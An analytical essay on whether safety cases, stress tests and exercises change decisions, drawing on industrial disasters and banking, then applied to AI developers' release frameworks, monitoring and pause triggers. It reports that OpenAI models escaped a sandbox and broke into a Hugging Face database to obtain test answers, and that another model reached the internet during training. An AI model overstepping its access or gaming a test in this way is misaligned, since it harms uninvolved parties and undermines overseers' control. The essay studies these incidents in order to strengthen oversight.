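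HSE's queries are better evidence of what changed because it read the documents. By March 1995, it had sent operators 588 formal notes raising concerns. In a limited sample of safety cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes in management. Another 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% to supply more information. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig couldn't show that the risks were tolerable, withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain, a decision comparable to cancelling a release.

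The 10% rate doesn't count any problems that operators fixed before submitting the document, which they had reason to do because they knew HSE would read it closely. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one but couldn't measure it, just as nobody can count the regulations that US agencies never proposed.

Other things besides the safety case also changed after Piper Alpha. Researchers from Aberdeen University asked managers at 21 companies what had influenced their safety management. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced them, while ten of the other 12 mainly credited the Cullen report. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations cost the industry £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. About 80% of that went on better hardware, such as emergency valves,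 which makes platforms safer with or without a safety case.

### Leaks and accidents since then

Oil and gas leaks are a more useful measure of safety than explosions because they happen often enough to track statistically and can cause a disaster like Piper Alpha. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp found that leaks in British waters declined by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% over the whole period, after allowing for the number, age, type and location of installations. The number of the most serious leaks fell much further, from an average of 19 a year in the late 1990s to 3.6 in 2011–12.

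The study can't show that the safety case regime caused this decline, though the decline fits the claim that safety cases work, and the news site Energy Voice reported it as a result of the regime. The study's data start after the regulations took effect, so there is no earlier trend to compare, and it has no comparison group of platforms without safety cases. Technology was also improving throughout the period. When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price to their model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. The price had no significant effect either, so the model may have been unable to separate the effect of the price from other changes over time.

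No platform accident in British waters has killed nearly as many people since Piper Alpha exploded in 1988. That is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because such disasters were always rare. The industry had operated there for about 25 years before the explosion. If such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, and nothing had improved, there would still be about a one in five chance of going the next 38 years without another.

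The evidence makes it likely that new hardware, a new regulator and safety cases together reduced the danger. We do not know how much of the reduction came from having to write the argument down.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can happen when the people writing a safety case already believe its conclusion. On 2 September 2006, the patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed its safety case the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

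Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They missed the fire risk from a hot-air duct and the equipment added for in-flight refuelling. The review's summary, reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified these dangers and prevented the loss.

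That conclusion assumes that someone would have found the danger and that someone would then have paid to remove it. The ministry was short of money at the time, so it might not have paid. But it could not fund a fix for a fire risk that nobody had recognised, and the completed safety case gave people a reason to stop looking.

In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed what had gone wrong with military safety cases in general. They were long and obscure, the ministry routinely outsourced them, the people who operated the equipment had too little say in them, and auditors checked whether the process had been followed. He called the result "paper safety" and had recommended renaming the documents "risk cases", so that authors would set out to find risks. A new name is a small remedy, but it addresses the right problem, because an author who sets out to show that an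 aircraft is safe can stop looking for dangers once the argument seems complete.

### Safety work that can't reveal a danger

Rae and Alexander (2017) named and defined this problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. A safety activity is "probatively blind" if it makes people more confident than what it reveals about real problems justifies. The activity must have taken place, been meant to provide information about safety, and left the beliefs of those in charge unchanged. The definition doesn't depend on whether those beliefs were true, because people usually learn that only later. They used official investigations to identify such activities that preceded four accidents. The table gives one for each accident.

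| Accident | Safety activity | How it reassured people |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 battery fires (2013) | The supplier drove a nail through a battery cell to see whether a short circuit would spread | The supplier used a development battery below its maximum temperature; Boeing and the US regulator missed the problem |
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion (2010) | The crew tested whether cement had sealed the well | Pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero; the crew blamed an unrelated effect and tried another pipe |
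| Loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* (2003) | Before the previous flight, NASA staff calculated a 99% chance that no insulating foam would break off a certain area | They left out known cases and counted missing records as flights without a loss; investigators later put the chance of a loss at 10% |
| Deaths in Australia's home insulation programme (2009–10) | Officials and consultants held workshops to list the risks | Early concerns about training and workplace safety disappeared from the final list |

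In the Australian case, the government was paying for insulation in private homes to stimulate the economy, and many of the installers were new to the work. Industry representatives had told officials about deaths in New Zealand from the same kind of foil insulation. By the time the risk register was final, it didn't include installers' safety, and four installers later died. Compiling the register had made officials less aware of the danger than they were before. A developer that keeps its discarded entries can check whether its own list has lost a danger in the same way.

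The Deepwater Horizon crew had a test result that showed the danger but decided the test was wrong. A bad result can mean that the product is unsafe or that the test is wrong, and people who expect good news tend to blame the test. They also examine bad news more critically than good news. Anthropic did something similar when it followed up only the worrying answers in its staff survey on automated research. Rechecking surprising results is sensible, but a fair check would also include some of the reassuring ones.

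Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make blindness more likely:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- The aim has shifted from safety to compliance.
- Success means finding no problems.
- Managers want certainty and a closed file.
- The team lacks the skill or information to do the work properly.
- The safety staff are separate from those who design or operate the system.
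- It would be hard to respond to a problem if someone found one.

The last condition is why timing matters so much. Once a company has fixed a launch date, staff know before they start the analysis that finding a new danger would be unwelcome. Officials treated the Australian programme's start date as fixed, and an industry representative said he had been told not to "rock the boat".

Rae and Alexander acknowledge that these are hypotheses. They chose large public projects that had ended badly and interpreted them with hindsight. Many projects that meet all seven conditions never have an accident. They propose a better test, which is to count how often ordinary safety work leads to a significant change. HSE's 10% is one such figure, though nobody knows what a healthy rate would be.

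### Fukushima

Sometimes the analysis reveals the danger but the organisation doesn't remove it. Rae and Alexander put this in a separate category, "neither blind nor safe". Better analysis wouldn't have been enough in such cases, because the people in charge already had a warning.

TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had such a warning in 2008. In 2002, a Japanese government body had published an opinion on where large earthquakes might occur off the coast. Japan Press Weekly (2011) reported that TEPCO calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima would cause tsunami heights of 8.4 to 15.7 metres. The plant was prepared for 5.7 metres. TEPCO said it needed to examine the accuracy of the results, and its own account describes the work as a "trial calculation" for an internal investigation.

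The company continued to study tsunamis. In 2009, it raised the plant's defences to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres, based on newer sea-floor data, and began surveying sediment for traces of an ancient tsunami, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International. Neither step protected the plant against a tsunami close to 15 metres high.

On 7 March 2011, TEPCO presented its estimates to the nuclear regulator. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed the regulator's earthquake safety section, told The Hindu's source that he was seeing them for the first time and had asked for a quick response. TEPCO planned to finish a new assessment of the plant by October. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant and led to three reactor meltdowns.

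TEPCO's spokeswoman pointed out that none of the findings were conclusive and that the government had not ordered immediate action. Both points are fair. The calculation assumed an earthquake in a place with no clear record of one that size, and a sea wall three times as high would have cost a great deal. But TEPCO treated the calculation as a question to settle before acting, when it could have made the rooms with the electrical equipment watertight or put backup generators on higher ground in the meantime. These precautions were cheap enough to be worthwhile even if a 15-metre wave was quite unlikely.

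The failure also went beyond one decision. Japan's parliamentary investigation found a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO, according to a ten-year review of the disaster (International House of Japan, 2026).

### Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

In July 2004, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for a week-long exercise in Louisiana. Several hundred officials planned for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary, slow Category 3 storm that would push water over New Orleans's levees, flood the city and kill more than 60,000 people. On 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city. Well over a thousand people died in the storm and its aftermath.

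Participants in the Hurricane Pam exercise had expected many residents without cars to stay behind. Yet when Katrina struck, the plan was still unfinished, a shortage of money had delayed follow-up workshops, and officials had done little to arrange buses and drivers. Tens of thousands of people waited for days in the city's stadium, its convention centre and elsewhere. In its 2006 report *A Failure of Initiative*, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that officials had only partly applied the exercise's lessons.

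Rescuers did use some of the exercise's ideas, such as taking people off roofs to nearby high ground first and moving them to shelters later. The evacuation by car before the storm also went fairly well, with more than a million people leaving the region. But Louisiana had improved its traffic plan mainly because Hurricane Ivan had caused huge traffic jams in September 2004. As with AI releases, a real incident seems to have prompted a faster response than a scenario did.

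Exercise Cygnus took place in Britain from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 900 people from government, the health service and local emergency planning responded to the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report, finished in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and warned that social care might be unable to cope. The government didn't publish it until October 2020, about seven months after the first national Covid-19 lockdown began.

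By June 2020, officials had completed only eight of the Cygnus report's 22 recommendations, partly because departments had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) criticised the government for failing to learn enough from its exercises. However, the emergency law that officials drafted after Cygnus proved valuable as the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

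The Inquiry's larger criticism was that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza and on coping with mass illness, and had given too little thought to stopping the spread. Cygnus began in week seven of a simulated pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so participants had no chance to discover that the country couldn't test and trace contacts on a large scale. Completing all 22 recommendations would have helped, but it would not have given the country that ability.

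In all three cases, the people who received the warning could postpone the response without breaking any rule, and the consequences of the delay were not visible until the disaster. None of the documents set a date by which someone had to act or explain why not.

### The plant that raised its wall

These cases are a biased sample. A prevented flood doesn't lead to a public inquiry, so warnings that worked are easy to miss, and a list of famous disasters will make organisations seem to ignore warnings more often than they do.

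The same tsunami provides a counterexample. A chapter by the US National Academies compares five nuclear plants on Japan's north-eastern coast, including Tokai Daini in Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima. In 2007, the prefecture published a new estimate of how high a tsunami could be. TEPCO applied the same wave source to its own plants and found that the waves would stay below the height it had already planned for. Tokai's operator found that its defences were too low and raised the wall around the seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres.

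The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres at Tokai in March 2011, high enough to go over the old wall and flood the pumps that cooled the plant's three emergency generators. Water got through a section of the new barrier that workers hadn't finished sealing and disabled one generator. The other two kept running and the reactor shut down safely. The flooding at the unfinished section is unusually good evidence of what would have happened to the other two generators without the new barrier.

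Tokai's managers were not necessarily wiser than TEPCO's. The prefecture's estimate for Tokai was public and called for about one more metre of wall, while TEPCO's calculation was internal, disputed and implied about ten more metres. A written warning seems most likely to work when the remedy is affordable and others can see whether the company has adopted it.

### How a bank stress test works

Bank stress tests come closest to attaching an automatic consequence to a scenario. Each year, the US Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession, including figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices. It then estimates how much each large bank would lose on its loans and investments, and how far its capital would fall. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners would lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything.

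Since 2020, the fall in a bank's capital under the stress scenario has directly affected how much capital it must hold. Suppose a bank has capital worth 12% of its assets, weighted by risk, and the scenario would reduce this to 8%. The fall of 4 percentage points, plus 0.5 points for a year of planned dividends, gives a buffer of 4.5%. The bank adds this to the basic minimum of 4.5%, so it needs 9% in normal times, and the largest banks need more. If it drops below its requirement, the rules limit the dividends, share buybacks and bonuses it can pay, whether or not its executives find the scenario's recession plausible.

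The first test of this kind began in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Supervisors examined the 19 largest US bank holding companies and estimated that they would lose about $600 billion over two years in the harsher scenario. On 7 May, they announced that ten of the companies needed $75 billion more capital in total. Nine raised enough by November, mostly from private investors. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more government money.

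This is a much clearer change than anything the North Sea studies show, because there was a written finding in May, a specific amount for each bank and a deadline. The finding was also partly new to investors. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that the market had largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much.

The scenario was not especially harsh. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%. The test probably worked in part because the US Treasury had promised to supply any capital that banks couldn't raise, so supervisors could announce a large shortfall without starting a panic. European supervisors had no such common fund when they tested 91 banks in 2010. They found seven short of capital, by a total of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July, and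 by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. This fits Rae and Alexander's last condition, since European supervisors would have found bad news much harder to deal with.

### Capital, lending and fitting the test

By the end of 2014, the large US banks in the stress tests held common equity worth about 12.5% of their risk-weighted assets, up from 5.5% in early 2009. New international capital rules and a recovering economy also contributed to the increase.

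The evidence on lending is better because researchers can compare tested banks with untested ones. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests lent less to small businesses and charged them more. Smaller banks took over some of the market, and total lending did not fall. A study of only the tested banks would have missed this second-order effect. Whether the shift made the financial system safer depends on how well the smaller banks could bear the risk.

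Banks also adapt to the tests. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks had higher capital ratios than other banks in the quarter when a test began, and that the difference reversed afterwards. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that a bank's projected losses in one year's test were a good guide to those in the next. A bank that can predict the result can choose assets for which the model projects small losses, even if they are no safer. If every bank does this, they may all hold similar assets.

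Keeping the models secret makes this harder, but it also makes mistakes harder for banks and outsiders to find. Changing the scenario more from year to year would help, but would make capital requirements less stable.

The most basic limit of a stress test is that it covers only the scenario somebody chose. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank wasn't due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. An earlier test might not have caught the problem, because the scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a deep recession with low interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

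## How to tie the document to the decision and check it afterwards

Bank stress tests have automatic consequences, but an AI developer mostly has to set up such consequences for itself. It can do so in five steps:

1. **Finish the analysis before fixing the launch date.** Every company has a rough date in mind, so in practice this means promising no date to customers or investors until the decision-makers have read the analysis.
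2. **Name the person who can stop the release, and a deputy.** Their pay shouldn't depend on the launch. If the chief executive can overrule them, the chief executive should have to do so in writing.
3. **Give each serious scenario a trigger and an action.** The trigger needs a number, a period and a data source that exists before launch, because nobody can tell whether reports have tripled without knowing how many there used to be. The action has to be something the developer can do within days. "Review the situation" is too weak, since a review can end in nothing.
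4. **Record the reasons for the choice.** These include the options the company rejected and the arguments of anyone who disagreed.
5. **Set a date for the look-back.** The record should list the predictions that someone will score on that date.

Records can easily leave out disagreement. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic had one of its models review the August 2026 Risk Report, the model wrote that senior people had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating. A later reader would have learned more from their arguments than from the fact that they disagreed.

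### A record for the repair agent

The record for the invented software-repair agent might look like this. The figures are also invented, and they match the earlier estimates where possible.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Maintainers of the 100 open-source projects that customers rely on most get the agent first, and paying customers get it 90 days later |
| Rejected option | General release at once |
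| Reasons | Early access cuts the estimated probability of mass break-ins from 0.06 to 0.015 and the expected loss by $9 million; waiting costs about $2 million |
| Disagreement | The head of sales expects a competitor to launch during the 90 days |
| Who can stop the release | The chief security officer, or the deputy |
| Starting point | A typical project gets four flaw reports a week, and the median repair takes 12 days |
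| Trigger | Within any 30 days of the first year of customer access, reports triple to 12 a week or the median repair time rises by half, to 18 days |
| Action | Access narrows to maintainers within two working days |
| Owner | The head of open-source partnerships, who checks the figures every Monday and can narrow access without asking anyone |
| Data source | Weekly counts from maintainers who agreed before launch to supply them, checked against the dates of published repairs |
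| Look-back | 30 days and one year after customers get access |

The first threshold is based on the maintainers' statement to the developer that they can check ten reports a week. A backlog therefore starts to form just before reports triple. At 12 a week, only eight or nine reports would be waiting after 30 days, less than a week's work. At 25 a week, there would be about 64.

Repair time is harder to measure. By day 30, a flaw reported on day 20 can't have taken 18 days to repair, and an average of finished repairs would include only the quick ones. The owner should instead take all reports that are at least 18 days old and count how many went unrepaired for 18 days. If more than half did, the median repair time has passed the threshold.

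A competitor's agent could also set off the trigger, and narrowing access would then do little good. But a company could argue about the cause for weeks while the backlog grew, so it is safer to narrow access first and restore it if the agent's own reports, which the developer can label, turn out to be a small part of the increase. Customers would lose a tool they pay for, so their contracts should say this could happen. The developer should also practise narrowing access before launch to find out whether two days is realistic.

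### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, the model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. OpenAI accepts that these reviews slow releases, and it cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

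The weak point is who makes the decision. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, but it doesn't specify when this review is required.

The company's guidelines for training are more specific on this point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Those responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Because each manager has a veto, one worried manager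 could stop the run, but each may assume that another has read the document closely.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that they would be enough but thinks they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

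In November, OpenAI also introduced software that connects the document to the work. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job that uses AI agents must have an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room, and the servers that run the model check this number before producing any output. If someone cancels the number, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job stops. This makes the safety case hard to skip, but a badly argued one would still let a job run if somebody approved it.

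OpenAI's closest equivalent to a trigger is a rule for alerts. When its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Uncertainty leads to a pause, much as it led to stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

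All these controls deal with what a model does on a computer within minutes or hours. The review before external release would be the natural place for triggers about what customers, criminals or employers do over several months, such as the repair agent's trigger.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dates from 2023, so there are good reasons to update it. But a company that revises a rule just as the rule starts to restrict it needs to show that the new version isn't simply easier to pass. It could do this by publishing what the old version would have required for the same model.

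### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

A promise to stop was once standard in safety frameworks. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards weren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in the early policies it compared.

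Anthropic's policy worked this way until February 2026. Version 3.0 replaced its fixed levels of safeguards with a requirement to make a strong case for safety, and it limited the pledge to pause to cases where Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic plans to at least match them.

The company's reason is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. This is a serious argument, because a pause by the most careful company would slow AI overall only slightly and would reduce that company's influence over how others build it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also believes the new version keeps the policy's original purposes, such as testing practices that others could adopt and pushing the company to reduce risks.

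thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagrees. The old levels were valuable to outsiders because they tied Anthropic's hands. If a safeguard turned out to be expensive, the company had to build it anyway or admit that it hadn't. Under the new version, Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. thezvi adds that nothing now makes the company maintain the practical ability to pause, so it may not be ready to do so even if it wants to.

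The objection is strongest where the condition depends on competitors. The owner of the repair agent's trigger can count flaw reports, but Anthropic's staff would have to judge whether the company is ahead when the answer could prevent a launch. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment doesn't raise the overall risk.

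Shared rules would remove much of the reason for these exceptions. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and has proposed thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before proceeding. But it hasn't yet specified where the first threshold is or how to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

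By August 2026, Anthropic had also reworded two of its thresholds. The one for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give people trying to make these weapons significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. So a model can stay below the threshold while doing something very close to what the old wording described.

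The old wording was vague, and one could argue for replacing it with something testers can check. But the change leaves more room for a dangerous model to pass. Anthropic could have kept the old threshold as well as the new one, and tied the old one to a milder action.

thezvi did change his mind about one part of version 3.0. He was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but after the August edition thezvi wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a good deal of alarming information that it could have kept to itself. The new policy seems to produce better information and weaker obligations. Outsiders learn more about the danger, but they can no longer say in advance what Anthropic will do about it.

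### What the filtering gap teaches about look-backs

Anthropic's Risk Reports include a simple look-back. In February, Anthropic said future editions would discuss key decisions and progress on safeguards since the previous edition. The August edition also corrected an old rating because the filters against biological misuse had been off on contractors' platforms for 11 months.

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed there. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so the company can prevent them. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

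That is reassuring about the 62. But Anthropic also acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its suppliers, and the red-teaming transcripts are where that person's questions would be hardest to tell from legitimate work. If three of the 378 transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. Reading all 378 would have been a modest task for a company of Anthropic's size.

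The case also shows why a look-back should assess the analysis as well as the outcome. The February report relied on filters that weren't running everywhere. As far as anyone knows, this gap did no harm, so checking only whether a catastrophe had occurred would have revealed no fault in the report. Anthropic handled this well by raising the old rating anyway and concluding that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

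A second incident supports that conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw on the same platforms to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which ran there without the biological filters for about two weeks.

A developer can make such errors easier to catch by listing the assumptions behind each rating and a test for each assumption. For example, an engineer could check in an afternoon that the filters run on every route to the model. For the repair agent, the test would be whether customers' software passes on the "possible" label.

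### Whether anyone had foreseen the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models escaped from their sandbox and broke into a Hugging Face database that held answers to the test. Reviewers looking back should check whether any document written before July had described such an event.

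The general danger was familiar. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calls a rogue model inside a company one of the biggest fears of many people who work with AI. One of the eight sabotage pathways Anthropic had published five months earlier covers a model that escapes and operates by itself, but none covers a model that attacks an uninvolved company to do well in a test.

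OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy" as research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. In May 2026, OpenAI extended its Frontier Governance Framework to cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during some internal uses.

People had foreseen this kind of event, though not this version of it, but their foresight had little effect. Research categories had no thresholds that obliged OpenAI to act. The Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, but required them during development only at the Critical level. A test of an unreleased model could therefore be covered by neither rule. A rule to stop the test if any agent reached the open internet, or a similar trigger, would have helped more than a more detailed scenario.

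OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This replay is useful because it tests a remedy against a real failure. But it is an easy test because the engineers already knew what had happened, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it.

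The next incident was a fairer test. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring didn't prevent this but flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, so this time staff found out while the run was in progress. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

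Outsiders may learn more from lawsuits, which can bring out internal documents. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Documents from that case could show who knew what before July.

### Gradual release as an alternative to prediction

Some developers prefer to learn from use rather than scenarios. OpenAI (2025) names "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps and adjusting along the way, as one of the foundations of its framework. It says in a statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it watches for misuse after release and uses the lessons to improve its models' defences.

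A small release gives real evidence of how people react, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still reverse it. Forecasts of these reactions are often wrong, as the audit of environmental statements found. Nobody in a workshop would have predicted exactly how much less employers on Freelancer.com would rely on cover letters.

The main objection to releasing in stages is that some effects can't be reversed. Nobody can recall published weights or a pathogen, and one release to the wrong person may be enough to cause lasting harm. The Hugging Face incident also happened before any release, so a plan to learn from customers would have started too late. Other harms may go unnoticed at every stage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi expects people to hand AI systems more and more authority because each step works well locally. Each small release would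 then look like a success, even if people were losing control overall.

A small release can also miss an effect that appears only at scale. Suppose the developer of the repair agent gives it to 5% of customers. If a full launch would raise flaw reports from 4 to 25 a week, the small release would raise them to about 5. Maintainers can check ten a week, so no backlog forms and the trial looks harmless. But a developer that had written down the backlog scenario would count reports as well as delays. It would see one extra report a week from 5% of customers and expect about 20 extra at full scale, for a total of about 24.

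Gradual release works best when the developer uses a prediction to decide what to measure. It suits harms that appear early and that the developer can undo, provided the developer has decided beforehand what would make it return to the previous stage. For harms that appear late or can't be undone, the developer has to rely on analysis and on tests before release.

Learning from use also requires someone to collect and share the evidence. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, recommend that developers publish information on how people use their models, research on effects such as those on jobs, incidents and user reports. They found that companies lack agreed standards and often have little incentive to publish, and that information about open-weight models is scattered among the many people who run them. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model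 Impacts*, Partnership on AI describes the progress of 13 organisations as uneven and warns that new laws and commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. If that continues, the public won't be able to compare a company's predictions with what happened, though a regulator may.

### Signs of a document written for show

A reader can often tell from the document and a few dates whether anyone meant to use it. These signs are roughly in order of how much they should worry the reader:

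- The company had announced the launch date before the analysis was finished, and no earlier draft exists.
- Nothing in the document could turn out to be wrong. It has no probabilities, dates or defined terms, so a look-back would have nothing to score.
- The triggers lead only to more discussion, or they depend on figures that nobody collects.
- A committee owns every risk, and no individual can narrow access without its approval.
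- The company reworded a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it, and didn't say what the old wording would have required.
- Every scenario ends with the safeguards working.
- The second or third edition reports no mistakes in the earlier ones.

None of these is proof. A launch can be safe even if the paperwork is late, and a first edition has no earlier mistakes to report. Length and polish are weak evidence either way, as the Nimrod safety case showed. A reader who can talk to the company can do a quick check by asking the owner of a trigger for its current value and what they would do if it fired tomorrow. The owner of the repair agent's trigger should be able to answer with last Monday's figures.
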